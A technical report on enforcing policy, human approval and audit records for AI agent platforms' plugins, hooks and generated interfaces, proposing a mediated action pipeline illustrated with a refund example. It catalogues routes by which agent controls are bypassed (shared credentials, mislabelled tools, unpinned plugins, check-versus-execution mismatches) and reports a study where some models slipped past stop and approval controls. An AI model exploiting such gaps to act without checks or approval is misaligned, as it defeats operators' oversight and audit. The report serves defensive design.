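# Keeping plugins and generated interfaces inside policy, approval and evidence recording in agent platforms

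## What agent platforms control, and where plugins and generated interfaces attach

An agent platform is software that lets an AI model act as well as write. A language model on its own can only produce text. It can suggest opening a calendar, filing a ticket or sending an email, but a person has to do it, and as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". A platform gives the model tools, which are functions the model can call by name, and runs the calls itself. Examples include Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT once a user has connected it to outside services.

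A tool call can cause an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the model, such as a payment, a sent message, a deleted file or data leaving the system. The operator (the person or organisation whose policy the agent must obey) relies on a policy that permits or refuses actions, human approval for the risky ones, and a record of what happened. These controls are easiest to apply to the model's own tool calls. But much of what a platform now runs comes from plugins, installable packages that add tools, code, settings or interface parts. A model or tool server also generates some of what a user clicks on, just before the user sees it.

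### One tool call, from request to effect

Many platforms reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and whose current version dates from July 2026. The host is the application that runs the agent, loads plugins and displays interfaces. It creates one internal client for each server. Servers are programs that offer tools and data, either on the user's machine or over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, obtaining consent and handling the user's authorization decisions.

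A shopping basket, an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates the sequence. Before the user asks for anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, plain-language description and argument schema. The host shows these definitions to the model. When the user asks for a box of printer paper, the model responds with a structured request that names the tool `add_item` and fills in a product code and the basket number returned by an earlier `create_basket` call.

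At this point the request is only text. Nothing has changed in the shop, and the host can still refuse the request or ask the user to decide. If the host allows it, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server's code then produces the effect, a change to the basket's contents, and sends a result back through the client to the model.

Everything between the model's request and the changed basket is ordinary software, so a developer can put a check there that does not depend on the model behaving well. After the call leaves the host, the only information the host receives is what the server reports. There may also be many other systems behind the server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists authorization servers, databases, internal services and commercial cloud software among the parts of a typical deployment, and these can belong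 to several organisations.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends user approval and logging of tool calls but does not require them. Under the specification, a human *should* always be able to deny a tool call, and clients *should* ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and log tool use for audit. "Must", which marks a requirement, is kept for other duties, such as that servers validate their inputs and that clients distrust a tool's annotations (the server's description of how the tool behaves) unless the server is trusted. A host that never asked its user anything and kept no log would be ignoring the recommendations without breaking a listed requirement. Whoever builds and configures the host decides whether the controls exist.

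### Policy, approval and evidence

Policy determines whether an action is allowed at all, given who requests it and with what arguments. In the approval step, an authorized person decides whether that particular action should go ahead now. Evidence lets someone establish afterwards what the agent proposed, the result of the policy check, who approved the action, and what the platform then did.

Claude Code's Manual mode has simple forms of the first two. According to Anthropic, the agent starts with read-only permissions and runs a built-in set of harmless commands, such as listing a directory, without asking. It asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system, and the user can approve the action once or allow it from then on. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* explains that Codex users can choose which tools of a plugin's server to enable and whether each one needs a prompt,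 and that these choices are stored in the user's configuration, not in the plugin.

The controls do separate jobs but depend on one another. Without a policy, a person has to approve every call and will probably stop reading the prompts well before a dangerous one arrives. Approvals are needed too, because otherwise whoever writes the policy has to decide in advance whether to allow every possible refund or deletion, and will end up with rules that are either too loose or so strict that the agent is not much use.

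A record blocks no action by itself, but some policies can't be enforced without one because they depend on what the agent did earlier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later wants to send a message outside the company. The message may be allowed normally but forbidden once the agent has read that material, and a policy engine that judges each request separately cannot apply this rule. The record is also the only way to check whether the action that ran was the one a person approved.

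The record depends just as much on the other controls, because a log that an agent can edit without permission is not reliable evidence of what the agent did. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder from which computer security takes many of its design principles, considers reliably recording tampering as a substitute for preventing it. It reports that designers rarely used this approach because a clever attacker can erase the stored traces.

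### Who writes the extensions, and what authority they have

An extension point is a place where a platform accepts code, tools, settings or interface parts from someone else. One plugin can use several extension points. For example, Anthropic describes a Claude Code plugin as a directory of skills, hooks, MCP servers and other components that the platform installs and loads as a unit, usually from a catalogue called a marketplace.

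Skills are the mildest kind. A skill is a file of instructions that the model loads when a task seems to need it, and its author may be the user, a colleague or a stranger. The instructions have no privileges of their own, but they influence a model that does. A skill can also include more than text. *Marketplace security*, from the coding tool maker Cursor, mentions scripts among a skill's supporting files, and in Claude Code a skill file's header can define hooks that stay active for the rest of the session.

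MCP servers come from software companies, an organisation's own developers, or anyone else who publishes one. A local server installed with a plugin runs under the user's account. A remote server runs on its owner's machines, with any credentials it holds or the user has granted it. A project can list its servers in a file that reviewers can read, but Anthropic warns that the file is incomplete because plugins and other levels of configuration also add servers. Anthropic checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server.

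Settings files contain no program, but they control which plugins are active, which hooks run and which tools require an approval prompt. The host applies these settings with its own authority. A code repository can include a settings file, so anyone with permission to commit to the repository may have written it. Codex loads a project's settings only if the project is trusted. Those settings then override the user's defaults, within limits that an administrator can enforce.

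A hook is code that the platform runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. Operators use hooks to enforce policy. In one example from Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the model calls a shell command that deletes a directory, and the host passes the command to a short script before running it. The script returns "deny" with a reason, so the host blocks the call and gives the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the normal permission procedure applies. Plugins, project files and skills can also register hooks, so outsiders' code can run through the same mechanism. A hook that is a shell command runs with the user's privileges.

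An administrator of Claude Code can block all hooks except those the organisation manages, which include hooks from plugins it has force-enabled. OpenAI skips a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted their current definition, and it excludes plugins with hooks from its public directory.

Claude Code also accepts hooks written as JavaScript functions, which lets third-party code run inside its own process. These functions can respond to events, add commands and draw panes on the screen.

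A generated interface consists of buttons, forms or views that a model, a tool server or a code generator produces at run time. The simplest example is a form. An MCP server can interrupt a tool call to request more information, and it supplies the message and the fields itself. The MCP Apps extension supports whole interactive pages, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a click in such a page is meant to go through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. The frame has little authority until the user clicks, but whatever the button requests may then carry the user's authority.

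Finally, a developer can embed the whole agent in another application. That application runs under its own account, possibly a service account that many customers share, and can send the agent control requests. In Claude Code, one such request adds a working directory during a session.

Kapner (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, objects that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, with no central vetting, code signing or sandbox. Anthropic's documentation confirms that a plugin from any marketplace can run code with the user's privileges. Cursor manually reviews every plugin in its marketplace, ships no binaries and stops blocked MCP servers from making calls. Such review makes users less likely to receive a bad plugin, but it doesn't limit the privileges of a plugin that passes.

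The model's requests go through the host, where the controls are, but a hook's shell command or a local server's own network connection may bypass it. The rest of this report therefore examines whether a plugin or generated interface can cause an effect that the platform did not check, did not put to a person where the policy required it, or did not record. To prevent such effects, the design under examination sends every effect through one mediated action pipeline, with a checkpoint that can stop an action before it takes effect.

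### The older ideas behind the checkpoint

The checkpoint comes from work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed an adversary who was already a legitimate user and could run his own programs. An installed plugin is in roughly the same position. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

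Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635, a mainframe whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check while the operating system did work for the program. The operating system could not serve as the monitor during that work because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

Anderson added that if the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A plugin's JavaScript functions, running inside the host's process, would struggle to meet that standard. Unless something confines them, an operator who admits them in effect adds all of the plugin's code to the checkpoint.

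Saltzer and Schroeder turned the "always invoked" condition into a principle, complete mediation: every access to every object must be checked for authority. They extended it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and required a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of systems that store the result of a check and reuse it. If a file's owner withdraws a colleague's access while the colleague has the file open, a system that relies on the earlier check will keep showing the file. Claude Code's option to allow an action "from then on" also reuses an earlier result. That seems fine for running a test suite, but less so for a command whose consequences change with its arguments.

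Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. They argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. Claude Code follows the principle for shell commands, since a command that matches no rule needs manual approval, according to Anthropic. The deletion-blocking hook is a prohibition, and it is tolerable mainly because commands it misses still go through the normal permission procedure.

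Researchers have since applied these principles to agents, but they disagree somewhat about how much to mediate. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies complete mediation to every message that enters or leaves an agent, and Tallam applies it to every step of the agent's reasoning loop. Keeping an agent's effects inside policy requires mediating only those effects. A checkpoint that does this has less to inspect, so it is more likely to be as small as Anderson wanted, but it will miss a bad plan until the plan turns into an action.

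A permission check can run every time and still allow the wrong action if it checks the wrong party's permission. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told the nearly true story of a compiler at a timesharing company that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user named the company's billing file as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, instead of the user's. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using. The company added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorize its use. The user would then give the compiler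 a capability for the output file instead of only the file's name.

The shopping basket raises the same problem. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, its number is a name, not a capability, so a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. Tallam treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy, and limits it to actions that every member of the chain may take. If the user may read and delete files, and the agent may read files and send messages, then the agent may only read files on the user's behalf. Tallam argues that the scheme is correct but gives no formal proof, and has tested the core of the policy engine, not a full system with a live agent. Any version of the scheme requires each request to identify who or what initiated it. If a request to send an email identifies only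 the host, the checkpoint cannot determine whether the user, the model or a plugin initiated it.

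## Why controls are missed at extension points

A checkpoint can evaluate only the requests that reach it. A bypass path is any route that leads from an extension point to an effect without crossing the checkpoint, and a plugin can open one even if nobody intends harm. Controls can also fail when a request does reach the checkpoint, if the action is described misleadingly or changes after the check. Many real flaws have more than one of the causes below.

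### A second path to the same effect

Developers usually attach a control to a tool, while the operator cares about the effect. Suppose an office assistant asks for approval whenever the model calls `send_email`. Later somebody installs a calendar plugin with a `create_event` tool that lets the model invite guests and add a note, which the calendar service emails to every guest. The operator wanted to approve messages that leave the company, but the model can now send them without approval because nobody thought of the calendar as a way to send mail.

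Claude Code had a similar flaw. In *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox*, the blogger rulestack (2026) explains that the agent's sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, isolated shell commands but not the agent's own file tools. Until version 2.1.251, an edit on macOS could therefore land outside the folder assigned to the agent.

Second paths are harder to spot when components call one another. In Kapner's article for Red Hat, a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script reaches an MCP server. The user agreed to the installation, but not to any of those steps individually.

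### Shared processes and credentials

A plugin that runs inside the host's process can use whatever the host can use. For example, a plugin might tidy the dates in support tickets. The host keeps in memory an access token that the ticketing service accepts in place of a password. The plugin can read the token and call the service directly. Because the token is valid, the service changes the ticket and logs the change under the host's account. The host's policy engine never receives a request, and nobody sees an approval prompt.

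The plugin's author may have made a direct call only because it was simpler to write. Any code that can make such a call can skip the checkpoint.

Moving a plugin to a separate process doesn't help much if it still runs under the user's account, since it can open the same files and often read the same stored credentials.

### Risk labels written by the party being judged

To avoid asking for approval of every call, a host needs a way to recognise harmless tools. The easiest way is to use a label such as "read-only", but the tool's author writes it.

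An accounting plugin might label its `preview_invoice` tool read-only because the tool leaves the invoice unchanged, even though it also emails a copy to the customer. A host that skips approval for read-only tools will let the tool send that email without asking. The Model Context Protocol's warning about labels from untrusted servers helps less here than it does against dishonest authors, because an honest author can still have a different idea of what counts as a risk.

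### Checks that read something other than what runs

The software that checks an action and the software that performs it may interpret the same words differently, or at different times. For example, an assistant might ask a manager to approve sending a sales report to a mailing list called "regional team". The manager knows all eight members and agrees, but a colleague adds an outside consultant to the list before the report goes out. The mail server looks up the list's members only when it sends the report, so the consultant receives it even though the manager approved the list without knowing the consultant would be on it.

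Shell commands are especially prone to this, because the host has to predict how another program will interpret a line of text. Checks on file names can also fail, because a harmless-looking name may be a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another, possibly sensitive, location. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found six products whose checks failed to stop such a link from taking the agent outside its workspace. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high-severity or critical and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

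### Reviewed code that differs from loaded code

Suppose a company reviews a currency-converter plugin on Monday and approves it by name. On Thursday the author publishes an update that also sends every amount to an analytics service. Anyone who installs the plugin on Friday gets code the company never reviewed. Kapner describes this as the ordinary behaviour of an unpinned installation, which fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

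Pinning is the usual remedy. The marketplace's catalogue lists a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact snapshot of the code, and the agent should install only that snapshot. AIR, a company that sells security for agents, published *Plugin4Shell* on 17 September 2026. It reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned snapshot but never verified that they had received it. The agent should compare the code on disk with the pin and abort if they differ, which *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a one-line fix.

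The vendors responded unevenly. AIR says it found the flaw in May and told all four in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | Public trace of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | None in the release notes; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry on verifying plugin checkouts |
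| GitHub Copilot | None reported | None found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Digital Matters found no vendor advisory or CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Users who read Claude Code's release notes to decide whether to update would have learned nothing about the flaw.

AIR also argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. AIR has a commercial interest in making the flaw look serious, since it sells its own marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect. OpenAI's changelog entry is better evidence that the check was missing than AIR's headline is.

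### Rules enforced only in the interface

Suppose a shop enforces a 100-euro refund limit only in the code of its refund form. The function behind the form accepts any amount. This works well enough while employees use the form, but an agent that calls the function directly bypasses the limit.

An approval dialog has the same weakness if it appears only when someone is at the screen. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, points to an exception in Claude Code's documentation. In an interactive session, the agent asks before it uses MCP servers listed in a project's file. In non-interactive runs, and in sessions that another application starts through Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), it cannot ask and loads the servers anyway. If it failed closed, meaning that it refused an action when a check or approval was unavailable, it would not load them.

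Tenable (2026) found a related fault in Anthropic's claude-code-action, which runs the agent in automated jobs on GitHub. The action enabled every MCP server a project listed, so a server could start without approval in a job with access to the workflow's secrets. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.78.

Rules written for the model are even weaker. A line in an instruction file that forbids changes to the production database may influence the model, but it doesn't block any calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

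### The October 2026 advisories

Five security advisories on coding agents and one agent-building kit appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. Cornelißen collected them:

| Product | Which check failed | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe (CVE-2026-109429) | The approval check interpreted commands differently from the shell | Before 2.25.4 | Update to 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code (CVE-2026-110202) | The approval check examined an altered copy of the command | All, up to 3.54.0 | None; the project has ended |
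| JetBrains Junie CLI (CVE-2026-111091) | Nothing stopped an untrusted project's MCP settings from running code | Before 26.8.3 | Update to 26.8.3 |
| Z.ai ZCode (CVE-2026-88755) | The agent connected to a project's MCP servers without asking | 3.11.2.6792 | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python (CVE-2026-96620) | The SDK passed on a session identifier without validating it | Before 0.2.121 | Update to 0.2.121 |

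According to Cornelißen, all five flaws share one pattern, in which the software checks something other than what finally runs. That describes Mistral Vibe and Roo Code well. But Cornelißen also notes that Junie and ZCode had no approval step to bypass. Their flaws look more like a second path to running a program, since a project could start one through its server settings without triggering the approval prompt used for shell commands. The SDK flaw has the highest severity rating of the five, but it affected only applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders.

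Mistral released its fix on 12 September, a month before the advisory, and the SDK's fix dates from 17 July, three months before. Delaying an advisory gives users time to update before the details become public, but an operator who updates only in response to advisories will run vulnerable versions for weeks after a fix exists.

### What three agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that connect a model to tools, so a framework's defaults end up in many products. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit covered whether each framework checks the actual argument values in a model's requested call against a policy before the tool runs,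 and refuses the call if the check fails.

All three restrict which tools the model can call, and none checks the values by default.

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by name, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run it. Callbacks can observe the call but not reliably veto it. A developer can add human approval.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. A person gets to review the call only if the tool's author wrote that step.
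- **The Stripe toolkit** has a list of permitted actions, and the operator can restrict the key it uses. Within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model chose.

An agent with permission to issue refunds can issue any refund that the application's key allows. Type checking can confirm that an account number is well formed, but not that the account belongs to the right merchant. Mellafe Zuvic calls this an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the framework uses the application's authority at the request of a model whose input may include a hostile document.

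Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account on a simulated payment service, and LangChain carried it out. ScopeGate, a gate that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same request because the account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts. It also blocked all 48 unauthorized requests in a prepared test suite and all 29 from a model that could adapt to earlier refusals, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the gate's own author. They had already exposed a hole in an earlier version, which accepted a payment amount that was not a number, so even a checkpoint of a few dozen lines needs testing.

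The audit covers public code at particular versions, excludes any checks Stripe's remote server may perform, and reports no vulnerability in the usual sense. The frameworks leave the decision to the developer by design, which is defensible because a framework cannot determine which accounts a shop considers legitimate. But a framework could block a payment tool until somebody supplies a policy, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. This would make the framework more annoying to try out, which is probably part of why these frameworks don't do it.

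Adding an approval step may not be enough. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested approval and stop functions in six frameworks and found that related calls could bypass a control. The frameworks also differed in how they handled repeated requests and timeouts. In five frameworks, forcing the calls through a common gate fixed the violations the tests had found.

### Why the same gaps recur

Extensions tend to come after the controls. The designers of a coding agent first assume a user at a terminal and build an approval prompt for shell commands. Plugins, project settings and automated jobs come later, and each can break an assumption behind that prompt. An automated job, for example, runs with nobody there to answer it.

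Companies also divide the work by feature. One team builds file editing, another builds the plugin installer, and another connects tool servers. If each team writes its own code for carrying out effects, each has to remember to call the policy engine with the right information before an effect happens. If ten teams each have an independent 95% chance of getting this right, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Sending every effect through shared code leaves one place to fix, although that code can still be wrong.

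Code generators can add ways to call a service faster than anyone reviews them. A generator reads the service's schema, a machine-readable list of its operations and their arguments, and produces a tool or a button for each operation. If a library catalogue's schema lists "search", "reserve" and "delete record", the generator makes three working buttons. It works only from the schema, which describes what the service can do but not what the operator permits. Hand-written tools commonly accept the model's input unchecked too. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports 617 security findings in six open-source projects, and this flaw accounts for 64% of them.

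The same omissions recur at different companies. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws through which a repository's settings for Git, the version-control program, could run commands in seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched at publication. The pinning flaw affected four agents and the link flaw six, so carelessness by a single team is unlikely to explain the pattern.

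The companies' mistakes are not fully independent, though. Their agents rely on the same Git and shells, and some share code. Roo Code, for example, began as a copy of Cline. Part of the pattern could therefore come from these shared dependencies rather than from how companies generally organise their work.

### From possible routes to actual use

A disclosed flaw shows that an attack route existed, but not how often anyone used it. ITPro reported no evidence that attackers had used the link flaw, and the "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline were exposed, not compromised. AIR also says that a malicious skill it built gained control of more than 26,000 agents. This suggests that an extension can spread widely, although researchers spread this one.

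Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) covers a harmful extension that had reached a marketplace by late October. The case shows that the danger is real, but one case is far too little to estimate how often such misuse occurs. A lack of reports is less reassuring than usual here, because an action that avoids the checkpoint may also avoid the record that would have revealed it.

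A model's own behaviour can also expose a gap. In *Stop Means Stop*, this happened in 14% of the runs in which GPT-4o called a tool subject to a control, and in 4% of such runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the other models tested stayed at or near zero, but the paper marks those results as confounded. The rates come from ten tasks and are weak evidence about newer models or ordinary workloads.

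Closing all extension points would remove the risks but also many defences, including policy hooks like the one that blocks a directory deletion. Tencent (2026) built Atuin, its defence against malicious code in AI-generated projects, on hooks that run before an action, and distributes it as a plugin. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, GitHub now lets administrators require that Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers come through plugins, so that a company has a single channel to supervise.

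A platform's risk therefore depends less on how many hooks it has than on who can install, change or remove each one, and what the hook's code can reach without requesting permission. A hook that only an administrator can alter may serve as part of the checkpoint if it meets Anderson's standard. If a hook comes from an unknown author and runs with the user's full privileges, the checkpoint has to restrict what it can do.

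## How a mediated action pipeline handles an action

In a mediated action pipeline, the model, plugins and generated interfaces can propose an action, but only the pipeline can perform it. Each proposal goes through nine stages, any of which can fail:

| Stage | Input | Output | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive | A tool call, plugin request or button click | A proposal and the channel it used | Refuse |
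| 2. Identify | The channel | The requester and delegation chain | Refuse |
| 3. Standardise | The proposal and requester | An action descriptor | Refuse if any value stays unclear |
| 4. Evaluate policy | The descriptor and earlier actions | Allow, ask or refuse | Refuse |
| 5. Obtain approval, if required | The descriptor | An approval for this action only | Refuse on rejection or timeout |
| 6. Write the intention | The descriptor, decision and approval | A record with a unique key | Refuse |
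| 7. Execute | The descriptor, key and credential | The service's response | Find out whether the effect happened |
| 8. Write the outcome | The response | A completed record | Block related actions until the records match |
| 9. Return the result | The outcome | An answer to the requester | Send the answer again without repeating the action |

The pipeline identifies the requester from the connection that carried the proposal, because a plugin could write any name in the proposal itself. The delegation chain lists each party the request passed through, for example an employee, the agent they instructed, and the plugin the agent called.

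The action descriptor is a complete, standardised description of the action, including its tool, arguments, requester and context. The pipeline builds it by looking up whatever the proposal leaves open. For the sales report addressed to "regional team", the descriptor would contain the team's eight addresses, and the report would go to those eight even if a colleague changed the list later.

The pipeline builds the outgoing request from the descriptor, not from the original proposal. It uses a credential that neither the model nor any plugin can read, because a plugin with its own copy could skip all nine stages.

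Until execution starts, the pipeline can fail closed. Afterwards a refusal comes too late, because the effect may already have happened. In pseudocode:

```
handle(proposal, channel):
    requester = identify(channel)
    action    = describe(proposal, requester)
    approval  = none

    if decide(action, history) is ASK:
        approval = ask_person(action, time_limit)

    lock(action.target):
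        decision = decide(action, history)      # check again
        if decision is REFUSE, or
           decision is ASK and approval does not fit action:
            write_refusal(action, decision)
            return "refused"
        key    = write_intention(action, decision, approval)

# also spends the approval
        result = execute(action, key)           # pipeline's own credential
        write_outcome(key, result)              # done, failed or unknown
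    return result
```

The pipeline checks policy a second time because a person may take hours to answer, and the situation can change in the meantime. The lock prevents another action on the same target from running between that check and the execution.

### A 480-euro refund from three sources

Anna works in customer support at an online shop. A customer paid 480 euros for a coffee machine, order 7315, and it arrived broken. The shop lets support staff refund up to the amount paid, to the card the customer used. Refunds above 200 euros also need a supervisor's approval. The proposal could reach the pipeline in three ways:

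| | Model | Returns plugin | Generated button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Tool call with order 7315 and "480.00" | Request with order 7315 and 48,000 cents | Click on "Refund in full" for order 7315 |
| Standardised action | Refund €480.00 to the original card | Refund €480.00 to the original card | Refund €480.00 to the original card |
| Decision | Ask a supervisor | Ask a supervisor | Ask a supervisor |
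| Recorded origin | Anna, through the agent | Anna, through the agent and the plugin | Anna, through the generated order page |

The button's proposal contains no amount, so the pipeline looks up how much "in full" is before it applies any rule. After that, it handles all three cases the same way. Anna's role permits refunds. The customer paid 480 euros and has received nothing back, so the amount is within the limit, but it needs approval because it exceeds 200 euros. The supervisor receives a request showing the amount, order and card, and approves it. The pipeline checks the policy again, records that it is about to send the refund, and sends it to the payment service. It then records the service's confirmation and reports the result to the component that made the proposal.

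The three records differ only in origin. Recording the origin is still useful because if the returns plugin produced a run of mistaken refunds, the shop would know which component to fix. Anna's click on the button counts as a proposal, not an approval, because the shop requires a supervisor's consent no matter how the refund starts.

The decisions match because the shop has allowed all three routes to propose refunds. If it had installed the plugin only to print return labels, the pipeline would refuse the plugin's proposal and still accept the other two, because under Tallam's rule every member of a delegation chain must hold the required permission. If all three proposals were for the same broken machine, the pipeline would pay the first and the policy would refuse the rest, because nothing would be left to refund.

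### Combining decisions

Several rules usually apply to one refund, and the safest way to combine them is to take the strictest result. A refusal overrides a requirement for approval, which overrides permission. The pipeline also refuses if no rule matches. For example, Anna's role permits the refund on order 7315, and the amount requires a supervisor's approval. If the fraud team has put a hold on the order, the pipeline refuses the refund without sending the supervisor a request.

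This lets the fraud team add a hold without reading everyone else's rules. It also means one badly written refusal rule can stop legitimate refunds across the shop, although employees will notice quickly.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and monitor that work in much the same way. An explicit denial overrides a permission that is still waiting for some requirement. Every effect must also be covered by two lists, the user's permissions and a ceiling that the application sets. A reviewer's approval cannot override a denial. For example, if only public data may leave by email, the monitor still blocks a confidential report that a reviewer has approved for sending, because approval does not make the report public.

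*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser approach, used in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. CUGA first applies blocking policies that match on keywords. When several policies match a request by meaning, a language model picks the most appropriate one. The model could pick wrongly, so this way of choosing seems better suited to guidance than to rules that protect money.

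Taking the strictest result is no longer simple when permissions run out with use. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete A once and B once. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the widened permission and leaves only the one for A. The agent can then no longer delete B, which the task allows, but it can delete A again, which the task forbids.

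Agenra includes a checker for such changes. In a test on 51 policy revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the revisions themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real policy changes break workflows. Certification also doesn't guarantee safety. The checker certified a revision that raised the number of permitted emails from one to two, though the task called for only one, because every existing workflow still worked.

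### Why the pipeline needs a history

The agent could refund the 480 euros as three payments of 160. Each is below 200 euros, so a rule that checks each refund separately would never require approval. A rule that checks the total refunded on the order would allow the first payment but require approval for the second, which would bring the total to 320 euros. The shop should store this total with the order rather than the conversation, so that starting a new conversation doesn't reset it.

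Tallam addresses the same problem by tying approval to a capability, "disburse value", instead of a named tool. This catches an agent that gives store credit in place of a refund. But a person must approve every action that needs the capability, so even a five-euro credit would need approval. Counting refunds and credits toward a single 200-euro threshold also catches the substitution, without sending every small credit to a person.

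*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it now proposes, and the state of the organisation. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In one of its examples, a financial firm keeps its advisory and trading sides apart, but an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a pipeline needs both agents' histories to detect the breach.

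*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much a monitor's decisions improve when it has the earlier steps as well as the current action. The paper tested AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor built by other researchers, on 300 cases. Given only the current action, AgentSpec decided 128 cases correctly. That was exactly the number of harmless cases, so it caught no violations. With the same rules and the earlier steps of each case, it decided 279 correctly. More than half of the cases were leaks that took several steps, so the gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary work.

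### Outcomes beyond allow and deny

A supervisor's approval is already a third possible outcome. Tallam's five-plane architecture has six, called interruption types, and treats allow and deny as limiting cases of them. Applied to the shop, they would work like this:

- Pause holds the refund until some condition resolves, such as a fresh check of Anna's permissions.
- Escalate passes the decision to someone with more authority, here the supervisor.
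- Narrow lets the agent continue with fewer permissions. After it reads the customer's payment history, for example, it can no longer email anyone outside the company.
- Modify changes the proposal, for instance by replacing a card number with a reference to it.
- Defer waits for an event until a deadline, such as the warehouse receiving the broken machine by Friday.
- Rollback returns to an earlier state and runs actions that undo what has happened since.

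Pause and defer overlap a good deal, since both wait for a condition. When the pipeline modifies an action in Tallam's design, the agent receives the modified action as if it had been the original. If the pipeline cut the refund from 480 to 200 euros this way, the agent might still tell the customer to expect 480. It would be safer to report the change to the agent, and to request a new approval if somebody had already approved the old amount.

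Tallam places these interruptions at seven mediation points in an agent's work: forming a plan, retrieving information, selecting a tool, generating the tool's arguments, committing the action, returning the output and emitting the audit record. The pipeline described here operates mainly when the agent commits the action, which is the last point at which software can stop the action without undoing anything. According to Tallam, it is also the only one of the seven points that every agent platform exposes.

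Tallam considers plan formation the most valuable point for a check. A check there could stop a forbidden sequence of actions before its first step. But few platforms expose the plan, and an agent can depart from it, so the check at commitment is still necessary.

Of the five planes, the reasoning plane decides once, using the full history and delegation chain, and the network, identity, endpoint and data planes enforce that decision with tools that companies already have. For Anna's refund, these four planes would open a connection to the payment service, issue a short-lived credential, check the machine that runs the agent, and limit access to the one order. Tallam allows some planes to confirm after an action has started, with a rollback if they fail. But Tallam also classifies an executed payment as something the system can't undo, so all four planes would have to confirm before the refund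 starts.

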